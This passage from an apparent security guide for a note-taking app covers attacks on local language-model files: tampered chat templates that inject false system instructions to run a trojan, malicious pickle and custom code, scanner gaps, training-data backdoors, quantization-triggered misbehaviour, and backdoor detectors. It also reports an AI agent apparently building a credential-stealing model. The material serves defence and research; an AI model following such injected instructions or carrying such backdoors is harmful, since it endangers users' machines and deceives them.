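The note-taking app gives its model no tools, so a bad template could falsify a summary or add a link to it but couldn't send the notes anywhere by itself. If the app displays links as plain text, the user at least has to copy a link to open it.

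### Tampered templates in public repositories

Attackers have now used this method outside the laboratory, as in the Mir2k files with the hidden trojan. Düzgün found them on 26 November 2026 in a scan of 3,273,389 repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these repositories held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, or about one GGUF repository in 45,000.

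By the next day, the five had 2,428 downloads. Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, although Düzgün describes the downloads as victims in the headline.

The Mir2k account's two models received 1,946 of the downloads. The account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with ordinary templates and replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates made every reply begin with the command that unpacks the trojan, but the user still had to copy the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, and run it. A vendor who reviewed either template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong.

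The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and was part of an agent with access to PowerShell. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

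Earlier surveys found different numbers of malicious templates. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined GGUF models for the data-analysis company Splunk and found none. *Canary* (2026), an audit by a tool of the same name, found 24.

| Survey | What it covered | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, data from January 2026 | About 156,000 GGUF models | Unexplained differences between the advertised template and the one in the file | None malicious |
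| *Canary*, 2026 | 185,000 models, more than 130,000 templates | Constructs that could run code or secretly change the output | 24 templates |
| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious models | 5 repositories |

Timing explains some of the difference, since the Mir2k models did not exist in January. The surveys also counted different things. Of the 24 templates in *Canary*, 20 contained code that could run in a program without a sandbox, and four only changed the model's output. *Canary* counts a template regardless of why someone wrote it, and one of the four came from a repository called `n0ni/test-qwen2.5-7B`, which may well be an experiment. *Canary* reports no false positives but describes its findings as prompts for review, so the 24 templates are best treated as candidates for a closer look.

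The number of templates a survey reports depends on its method. Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184, according to ThreatRoundup, while Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April. Hodgkinson removed duplicates and minor variations, which left about 50 to read. Grouping similar templates more aggressively makes it easier to overlook one with a few extra lines.

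All three surveys suggest that tampering is rare. They can't rule out templates whose authors disguised the condition well enough to escape the search.

### Tokenizer files, generation settings and configuration

If someone swapped the numbers for "not" and "now" in the tokenizer's list, the model would process each word as the other when reading notes, and the two words would also be swapped in the summaries users see. The weights would be unchanged, and most summaries would look fine.

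With an exact copy of Qwen's original repository, the maker can detect a changed tokenizer by comparing hashes. A GGUF file stores the tokenizer in a different layout, so the maker needs a small program to compare the two tokenizers' entries. This comparison is worth doing once for each file the app recommends.

Generation settings control how the runtime chooses each next piece of text and when it stops. A bad randomness setting makes the summaries erratic, and the wrong end marker may let the model keep writing after the summary is complete. These settings can't run code. The app can override the publisher's values by sending its own with every request.

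Most wrong values in the model configuration stop the model from loading or make it produce nonsense, which the maker would notice. The configuration is only data, but in repositories for Python programs it can contain an `auto_map` entry, which names Python files in the repository that the loader should use.

### Custom code and the `trust_remote_code` switch

Publishers include Python files when a model has an architecture that the standard libraries don't support. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, executes these files only if the developer changes `trust_remote_code` from its default of `False` to `True`. The publisher's code can then do anything the developer's own program can do, including reading files and sending them elsewhere.

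The fake Llama model that Hugging Face disabled in November 2026 relied on this switch. According to the security company JFrog, whose findings ThreatRoundup summarises, the model's `auto_map` entry pointed to a program for stealing credentials. With the switch on, that program ran before the loader read any weights. Two pickle files in the repository also contained the program, and the chat template was written to escape the Jinja sandbox.

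An AI agent had apparently built the model and exposed its involvement by testing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog found no other victims. The account's next model contained no weights and no pickle files for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning.

The program sent the data it stole to a Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the site would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing model-loading servers to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

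Leaving the switch off has not always stopped a repository's code from running. In 2026, researchers found several ways past the switch in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one of them. The library checked the switch in the function that downloads a model, rather than at the point where it loads the code. If a program bypassed the download function, a repository's code could run with the switch set to `False`. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixes this.

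OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) describes a "time of check to time of use" flaw, in which something changes between a check and the action the check was supposed to protect. Pinning the commit should make such a change harder.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 27 July 2026) reported that a malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it through the affected functions in Hugging Face's diffusers library. The library has about seven million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The note-taking app doesn't contain diffusers, so these flaws don't affect its users. A vendor whose product generates images in Python has good reason to update the library promptly and to load unfamiliar models only in an isolated environment.

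### Pickle files

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild objects. Some instructions import a function from a library, and others call it. Legitimate files need both kinds to reconstruct the model's arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use them to import and call a function that runs system commands as the file loads, before anyone has used the model. Safetensors files contain no such instructions.

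Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Publishers of these models include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the format alone is not a sign of bad intent.

Restricted loaders reduce the risk by allowing only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the library that reads most of these files, has used such a mode by default since version 2.6, and this mode blocks the pickle files in the JFrog case. But legitimate models sometimes need functions that aren't on the list. One restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. When a legitimate model fails to load, developers are tempted to turn the restriction off.

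Warnings about a model don't necessarily reach the people who use it in their software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged, many of them for unsafe pickle files, and searched for their names elsewhere:

- 3,757 of the models appeared in code on GitHub, in 5,040 different projects.
- Projects that used them had produced 185 software packages.
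- Other people had trained 419 new models from them.
- 1,239 demo apps on Hugging Face used at least one.

These numbers measure exposure, not infections. A flag may mean only that a file can run code, and the model with the most references was one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The most widely used of the others was `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a sentiment classifier. Only four of the 24 models trained from it had moved to safetensors.

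Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from, and some developers set `trust_remote_code=True` in the same line that named the model. This is a poor result for models that a public database had already flagged, although the method finds only common patterns and would miss a check that a few careful developers had written.

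### What Hugging Face's scanners check

According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face compares uploaded files with known malware, scans pickle files for dangerous instructions, and runs checks by Protect AI and JFrog on model formats and binary files. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models by the spring of 2026 and flagged 51,700 of them.

None of these scanners checked chat templates for instructions. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with tampered templates, and no scanner flagged them. They reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared. According to ThreatRoundup, the scanners also did not flag Düzgün's malicious files in November.

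Hugging Face's malware scan also covers only files under 2 GB, according to Cornelißen. Muniment's Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-4B is 2.78 GB. The note-taking app uses bartowski's version, which keeps more of the weights at high precision, so its model file is also too large for the scan.

The scanners have also missed malicious pickle files, which they are supposed to catch. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malware in two models on the site. Two scanners had reported no problem and a third apparently did not recognise the files as pickle, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. In March 2026, a supposed Qwen2 model was in fact a 10.2 kB pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it had been online for three days, with 108 downloads, and that every scanner either showed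 "No issue" or had not finished. A scanner and a runtime can also read the same file differently, so the scanner may miss code that the runtime executes.

Qin and colleagues examined the scan results that Hugging Face shows users. Of 8,859 files with a result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle-based files had no valid result. A page may therefore show no warning because no scanner has successfully examined the file.

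Scanners also flag harmless models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in the same study. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It examines what a pickle file does with each imported function, while older scanners mostly look at the function's name. The researchers assembled the collection themselves, and new attacks may be harder to catch.

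A vendor should find out what caused a warning. A clean result is weak evidence, and for a GGUF file of several gigabytes it is almost no evidence.

### Defences for an app like this one

The app can accept only GGUF model files, and the maker can use only safetensors when working with original weights, since neither format can run code. This stops attacks through pickle files and, if the app also ignores any Python files in the repository, through custom code. It would have blocked both models in the JFrog case but neither of Mir2k's, which were GGUF files.

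**The maker can set the template in the app's own configuration.** llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option replaces the template in the model file with one the maker supplies. The maker extracts the template from bartowski's file, compares it line by line with Qwen's `chat_template.jinja`, and finds the reason for every difference. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) recommends this comparison to anyone who deploys such models. The maker then includes the reviewed version in the app and publishes it with the other settings.

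Fogel and colleagues doubt that the comparison would work for a whole platform, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and every change would trigger an alarm. This is much less of a problem for a maker with one model. Qwen's template is under 8 kB, and someone who knows Jinja can read it in an afternoon. Reading all of it is important because the injected blocks in the study were fewer than ten lines long.

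A fixed template protects only this app. If the user opens the same file in LM Studio, that program will normally apply the template in the file. The maker also has to watch for corrections from Qwen and supply another template if the app switches models.

Rendering templates in a sandbox prevents them from running code on the user's computer. In 2024 a researcher found that a template could do this through llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, because the package rendered templates without restrictions. Transformers has a sandbox, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers still use Jinja without one. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp itself, render templates without Python, so they aren't exposed to this attack. A sandbox has no effect on templates that only add text, because adding text is their normal function.

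**Unexplained data at the end of a GGUF file is a reason to reject it.** The file's header gives the position and size of every array of weights, so a program can calculate where the last one ends. If the weights begin at byte 12,000,000 and the last array ends 2,780,000,000 bytes after that, the file should be 2,792,000,000 bytes long, apart from a little padding. A file of 2,803,470,000 bytes would contain an extra 11.47 MB, the size of Mir2k's trojan, that no runtime will read.

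The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on recognising the malware. That matters because one of Mir2k's files contained the trojan in compressed form, without the usual signs of a program, and the other had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would have missed it. The safetensors loader does an equivalent check itself and refuses any file that its arrays don't fill exactly.

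In the lab, Düzgün also hid data in two other places in a GGUF file, and researchers showed in 2021 that malware can fit into the least significant bits of the weights. Such data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can remove hidden data without changing the weights, but the cleaned file has a new hash and no longer matches the publisher's signature. If a publisher can't explain something in a file, choosing another publisher makes more sense than repairing the file.

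A scanner can flag templates that test the user's words and then add instructions. Fogel and colleagues report that such rules would have caught both tampered files in their evaluation, but an attacker who expects the scan can rewrite the condition so it no longer matches. For a maker who recommends a single model, reading the template is more reliable.

The note-taking app can limit what the model's output can do by treating it all as plain text, never executing it, and giving the model no access to other files or the network. The attacks in November needed a user who would paste a command into PowerShell or an agent with permission to run one. With these limits, if all the other checks fail, a summary may still be wrong or misleading, but it can't install anything.

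## Harmful behaviour and defects inside correctly verified weights

Even if the hash of the note-taking app's file matches, someone has rebuilt all 441 tensors exactly, and the chat template is Qwen's own, the model could still insert advertisements into summaries or write nonsense. These checks compare the file with a reference, such as a recorded hash or the 16-bit weights, without running the model.

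Bad behaviour can get into such a file in three ways:

| Cause | Does the 16-bit model misbehave? | Result of an exact rebuild | Best way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a backdoor during training | Only when the trigger appears | Match | Backdoor detectors, which miss some |
| Someone prepared the original weights to misbehave after quantization | No | Match | Tests of the quantized file |
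| The converter chose a recipe that doesn't suit the model | No | Match, if the rebuilder uses the same recipe | A short test on real tasks |

### Backdoors planted in training

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor. An outsider can also plant one by data poisoning, which means getting harmful examples into a model's training text. Much of that text comes from public web pages, so an honest trainer could unknowingly sign weights that contain an outsider's backdoor.

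In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

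In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

The figure of 250 applies to this one behaviour, which is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. The researchers also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German and one that makes a chat model obey harmful requests. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, but the number needed was not always 250.

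The main experiments also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The models were trained on only about 10 to 40 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, while companies usually train small models on far more. The study shows that a huge training set is little protection in itself, but because of these limits it doesn't show that 250 web pages could put a working backdoor into a finished model like Qwen3.5-4B.

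Trainers can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor either. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that several standard methods left backdoors in place and one made them harder to detect (cited in Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Quantization gives many different weights the same code. With a scale of 0.06, for example, every weight between 0.39 and 0.45 becomes code 7. By adjusting billions of weights within such ranges, an attacker can make a 16-bit model that behaves well but misbehaves when quantized to 4 bits.

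Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They targeted nine GGUF quantization types, from Q2_K to Q6_K, including Q4_K_M. In their scenario, the attacker publishes only the full-precision weights, which pass the usual tests. Someone else then quantizes them with unmodified software and unknowingly publishes a harmful file.

The researchers tried three harmful behaviours: writing code with security flaws, mentioning McDonald's in answers, and refusing ordinary requests with plausible excuses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with weights prepared to work against all nine types at once. The last column shows the rise from full precision for the worst of the nine types.

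| Measure | Original model | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, Q4_K_M | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with a detected security flaw | 28.5% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.0 points |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 23.4% | 30.1 points |

At full precision the prepared model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful tester might well have preferred it. Quantizing the insecure-code model to Q4_K_M hardly changed its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, was 65.6% at full precision and 64.8% as Q4_K_M. In a separate test, attempts to make a prepared Qwen2.5-3B answer harmful requests succeeded 8% of the time at full precision and 94% of the time as Q4_K_M.

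Liu and Tsai note that an exact rebuild can't expose this attack, because the rebuilder starts from the same prepared weights and gets the same harmful codes.

For the note-taking app's file, the attacker would have to be Qwen or someone who could alter Qwen's release. The risk is greater with the many fine-tuned variants that strangers publish and converters then quantize on request. It is also unclear how well the attack would work against bartowski's recipe, because bartowski uses a calibration file and Egashira and colleagues attacked quantization without one. When they tried the same attack on GPTQ, a different method that uses calibration data, the share of insecure code still rose from 4% to 57%, but the McDonald's attack almost stopped working.

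A converter can defend against the attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which moves some of them to a different quantized value. In the experiments, this brought code security back to the original model's level. But the right amount of noise was about ten times larger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.1-8B, and too much made the model worse. The converter would also have to publish the noisy weights or the random seed so that others could rebuild the file.

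Published test results for the original model are poor evidence about the quantized one, so the app's maker has to test the Q4_K_M file.

### Theoretical limits on finding backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) argues that no amount of testing can find every backdoor. It proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

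One proof shows that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that people who can run the model but can't look inside it have no feasible way of finding. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, so without the secret key, producing an input that triggers it is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, as most internet security does.

The other result limits what the maker of the note-taking app can hope to find by inspecting the weights. For some training methods, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the complete model and its training data. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training requires. The proof covers methods that use "random features", in which part of the model is random and never changes. Language models like Qwen3.5-4B aren't trained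 this way, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But unless the cryptographic assumptions are wrong, no detector can work for every kind of model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attacker has to teach the model which inputs are triggers by showing it labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a program that recognises the triggers equally well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker's model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted this kind of reconstruction.

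The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the randomness, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does. The defender also needs a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a vendor examining a new file does not have. The result should be most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected such inputs and want to block other inputs that trigger it.

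### How well current detectors work

Most practical detectors look for traces that ordinary backdoors leave. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs only the model's files. It doesn't need a clean version for comparison or any idea of what the backdoor does. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat parts of their poisoned training data, often including the trigger.
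2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the trigger while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs sharply from the normal one.
4. It ranks the pieces by how strongly they show these effects.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single punctuation mark from the trigger was enough.

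According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It did less well on six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them.

Several newer detectors look at how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches these changes for a backdoor's trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the changes and asks for a verdict. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the changes to monitor prompts while the model is in use. Other methods, including the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026),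 don't need an earlier version of the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) only runs the model, feeding its outputs back in as prompts.

| Detector | Needs an earlier version? | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | No | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | Yes | 40 of 47 models | 7 of 320 clean models |
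| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Yes | All models tested | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | No | 3 of 3 models | All 5 clean models marked "suspicious" |
| *Watch the Weights* | Yes | 93% to 100% of prompts with a trigger | Under 1% of prompts |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | No | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

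These figures are hard to compare, because each team tested its own backdoors and some used very few clean models. A scanner that flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 in the Microsoft test. The two false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* came from harmless models trained at a different speed from the rest, which suggests that ordinary differences between models could cause more false alarms.

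A detector with a false-alarm rate of only 2.2% would flag about 72,000 clean models if someone could run it on all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. A vendor with one model, by contrast, can investigate any warning it gets.

Some detectors also depend on information that an attacker might influence. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the planted behaviour replaced a web address. When the instructions described this replacement as intended, the reviewing model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoors. A vendor using such a reviewer shouldn't let it rely on the publisher's explanation in the model card.

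Some backdoored models don't repeat their poisoned data. In *TARE* (2026), researchers collected 300,000 outputs from a model whose backdoor worked every time and found none of the planted text. This wasn't a direct test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers started the outputs with short random text and had planted random strings. But it shows that the scanner's first step could find no poisoned data in a backdoored model.

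Methods for finding backdoor triggers did worse in a larger comparison than in most of the individual results. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. The most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word pieces and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had put it on the list. A real defender wouldn't have that help, especially if the trigger was a whole phrase. Three methods that search for triggers by optimisation never found the planted one.

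The ranking can also mislead. In one Qwen3-4B model that judged whether messages were safe, 97% of the random candidates changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose answers change this easily is suspicious anyway, and a vendor could reject it without finding the trigger.

A detector can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model with a backdoor whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but someone who saw the list would know what to test next.

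Another approach is to detect when a model starts to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* used simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model was about to follow its hidden goal. The classifiers scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Anthropic had trained the backdoored models itself for an earlier study, and backdoors made by someone else might be harder to detect this way.

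The weight-comparison methods are suited to checking a third party's fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B against Qwen's own. They are less help with Qwen's release, because Qwen also made any earlier version, and poisoned text could already have affected it. Microsoft's scanner doesn't have this problem, and it was tested on models of similar size. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company hasn't explored using it on models that handle images as well as text, as Qwen3.5-4B does. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. If it found nothing in Qwen's weights, the app's maker could be somewhat more confident in them, but not certain.

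### Official files that don't work

Honest converters also publish files that don't work. To find out how often, Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 305 GGUF files from Ollama's official library and 22 popular ones from Hugging Face. The 305 were all the versions in 15 model lines that could write code, had a stated quantization level and took up no more than 8 GB.

Patodiya first gave each file 15 short programming tasks that working models solve easily. A file was flagged if it solved at most two while more precise versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then gave the flagged files a standard set of 164 tasks and called a file non-functional if it solved fewer than 10% of them.

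Seven official files failed. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two were Llama 3.2 1B and one was Phi-3.5-mini. All seven stored most of their weights at 2 or 3 bits. Of the 48 official files that stored models of up to four billion parameters at those levels, about one in seven failed, compared with none of the other 257 official files.

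The broken models run without crashing. One produced a stream of unrelated words. Another wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, but not the code itself. Someone who only glanced at this second answer could think the model worked.

For the new version of the study, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights without calibration. Every tensor matched, so faulty conversion doesn't explain why those models didn't work. The first version had blamed faulty conversions after comparing the Qwen and Phi files with bartowski's versions, which use calibration.

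Patodiya added a calibration file while keeping the weights, software and precision of each tensor the same. At three of the four levels where Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had failed, it went from solving none of the 164 tasks to solving between 76 and 113. It still performed poorly at the fourth. The same recipe without calibration worked on the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so a vendor can't tell from the recipe alone whether a model will work.

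Two of the Hugging Face files contained no chat template, so the runtime used a generic one, and the models kept generating text, inventing further conversation. With the correct template, the models solved 98 and 101 tasks, up from 16 and 18. A test has to use the same template and runtime as the finished app, or it may miss a fault like this or lead testers to the wrong file.

Ollama was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged in October, two months after the first test. One of them, the Phi-3.5 file, was also on Hugging Face under three unrelated names, so a user who tried another download might have got the same broken weights.

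The note-taking app's file is in a safer group because it has 4-bit weights and bartowski used calibration. Patodiya's 4-bit rebuild of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 129 of the 164 tasks even without calibration. A maker who wants to offer a smaller 2-bit file for old laptops should test it especially carefully.

Quantization can also cause less obvious damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether quantized models could still define rare words. At Q4_K_M, models with at least a billion parameters kept this ability, except for one version of Llama 3.2 1B that lost 5%. At lower precision, small models often still used a rare word fluently when they could no longer define it. In a note-taking app, this could produce a summary that repeats a technical term correctly but explains it wrongly.

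### What an acceptance test can establish

An acceptance test is a fixed set of tasks that a file must pass before the vendor recommends it. Patodiya's 15 tasks take about 30 seconds per file on a home graphics card, not counting the download. Patodiya checked 66 passing files further and found none non-functional. The tasks cover only Python programming, so the note-taking app's maker needs a set of tasks based on notes, run with the app's own template, instructions and settings.

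If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n.

Suppose the app has 10,000 users who each summarise five notes a day, or 50,000 summaries a day. The table shows what a test with no failures would rule out.

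| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad summaries per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 9,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

At ten seconds per summary, 3,000 prompts take a little over eight hours, which is reasonable for a test the maker runs once per file. If one of the 3,000 fails, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

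The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will send. If the maker writes ten notes and changes the names and dates to make 3,000, they learn little about other kinds of notes. A good set would include long notes, tables, rare terms and every language that the app supports. The limit also covers only failures that the maker can recognise. A program that checks only a summary's length, for example, won't detect a wrong date in it.

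Ordinary defects and the quantization attacks described above show up quickly because they affect many normal prompts. If a model mentions McDonald's in 77% of its answers, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of five answers will mention it.

Backdoors with rare triggers are different. Suppose each random test prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the trigger. The probability of meeting it at least once in a million prompts is:

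1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

That is a 0.1% chance. For a 95% chance, the maker would need about three billion prompts, which would take one laptop roughly 950 years at ten seconds per prompt.

Users would almost never type such a trigger by accident either, but an attacker who knows it can put it in an email or a shared agenda and wait for the user to paste the text into a note. The average failure rate can therefore be close to zero even when the attack works every time the attacker tries it.

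### Comparing the file with the unquantized model

An acceptance test shows whether the Q4_K_M file is good enough for the app. Comparing the file with Qwen's 16-bit model shows what quantization changed. The comparison often needs fewer prompts, because the maker can measure small changes before they are large enough to cause wrong summaries.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The maker can run both models on the same text and compare these probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

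D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the quantized model's, and the sum covers all tokens. D is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

Suppose a summary has reached the words "The meeting is on" and only two continuations are possible.

| | Friday | Monday | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 10% | |
| Quantized model, mild change | 85% | 15% | 0.01 |
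| Quantized model, serious change | 30% | 70% | 0.79 |

llama.cpp includes a program that does this calculation over a long text. The average shows how much quantization changed the model overall, but a few large differences can disappear in it, so the maker should also look at the places where D is highest. The text should include the app's own instructions and typical notes. A model that misbehaves only when it summarises may look normal on encyclopedia articles.

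Perplexity is a simpler measure and needs only one run per model. The five non-functional files that Patodiya measured had between 27 and 5,700 times the perplexity of the original models, while the 4-bit files stayed within about 5% of the originals. But one calibrated file had about six times the original's perplexity and still solved 76 of 164 tasks, so a high value is a reason to run more tests, not proof that a model is useless. *Saying, Not Knowing* also found that perplexity catches unusable files but can miss the loss of a particular ability.

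Task scores are closer to what users care about, but two versions of a model can have similar scores and still get different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B made with different methods. Their scores on 1,000 maths questions differed by only 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of the answers were right in one version and wrong in the other, and 8.5% went the opposite way.

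The same happens when people compare compressed models with their originals. Across 1,707 such comparisons, the share of questions on which only one model was right was typically about five times the difference in their scores. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the models got different questions right.

To claim that the quantized model is as good as the original, the maker first has to choose how large a difference would be acceptable. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test rarely finds one. Singh recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the true difference is smaller than the chosen margin. If the two models truly perform equally well, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of confirming it is about:

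n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions that only one of the models answers correctly, and m is the margin. The factor 6.18 comes from the 80% chance and a 5% limit on wrongly declaring the models equivalent. With a typical d of 12% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.0004, or about 1,855. A margin of one point needs four times as many questions. If the quantized model really is slightly worse, the test needs more questions than the formula gives.

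Few publishers meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and in no case had the publisher stated a margin in advance or released the individual answers behind the claim.

The maker of the note-taking app could have both models summarise 2,000 notes and mark each summary correct if it keeps the dates, names and decisions. The marking rules need to stay the same throughout. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's score from 23% to 57% on the same output.

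Neither the divergence nor the task scores will reveal a backdoor introduced during training, because the original model contains it too. Both models misbehave when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise, so comparing them shows little difference.

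## The vendor's record of recommended models and their settings

Once the note-taking app's maker has pinned, hashed, traced and tested a file, the results are probably spread over a test folder, a few notes and the app's source code. A manifest collects them in a machine-readable list of the vendor's recommended files, with their hashes and settings. The app uses the manifest to download and run the model, and outsiders can use it to check the maker's work.

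### A manifest for the example file

The manifest for one model might look like this. The maker fills in the values in angle brackets from the repository, the file or its own tests.

```yaml
manifest_version: 12
expires: 2027-01-04
models:
  - status: recommended
    repository: bartowski/Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF
    commit: <commit identifier, from the repository>
    file: <name of the Q4_K_M file>
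    size_bytes: <exact size of the file>
    sha256: <SHA-256 of the Q4_K_M file>
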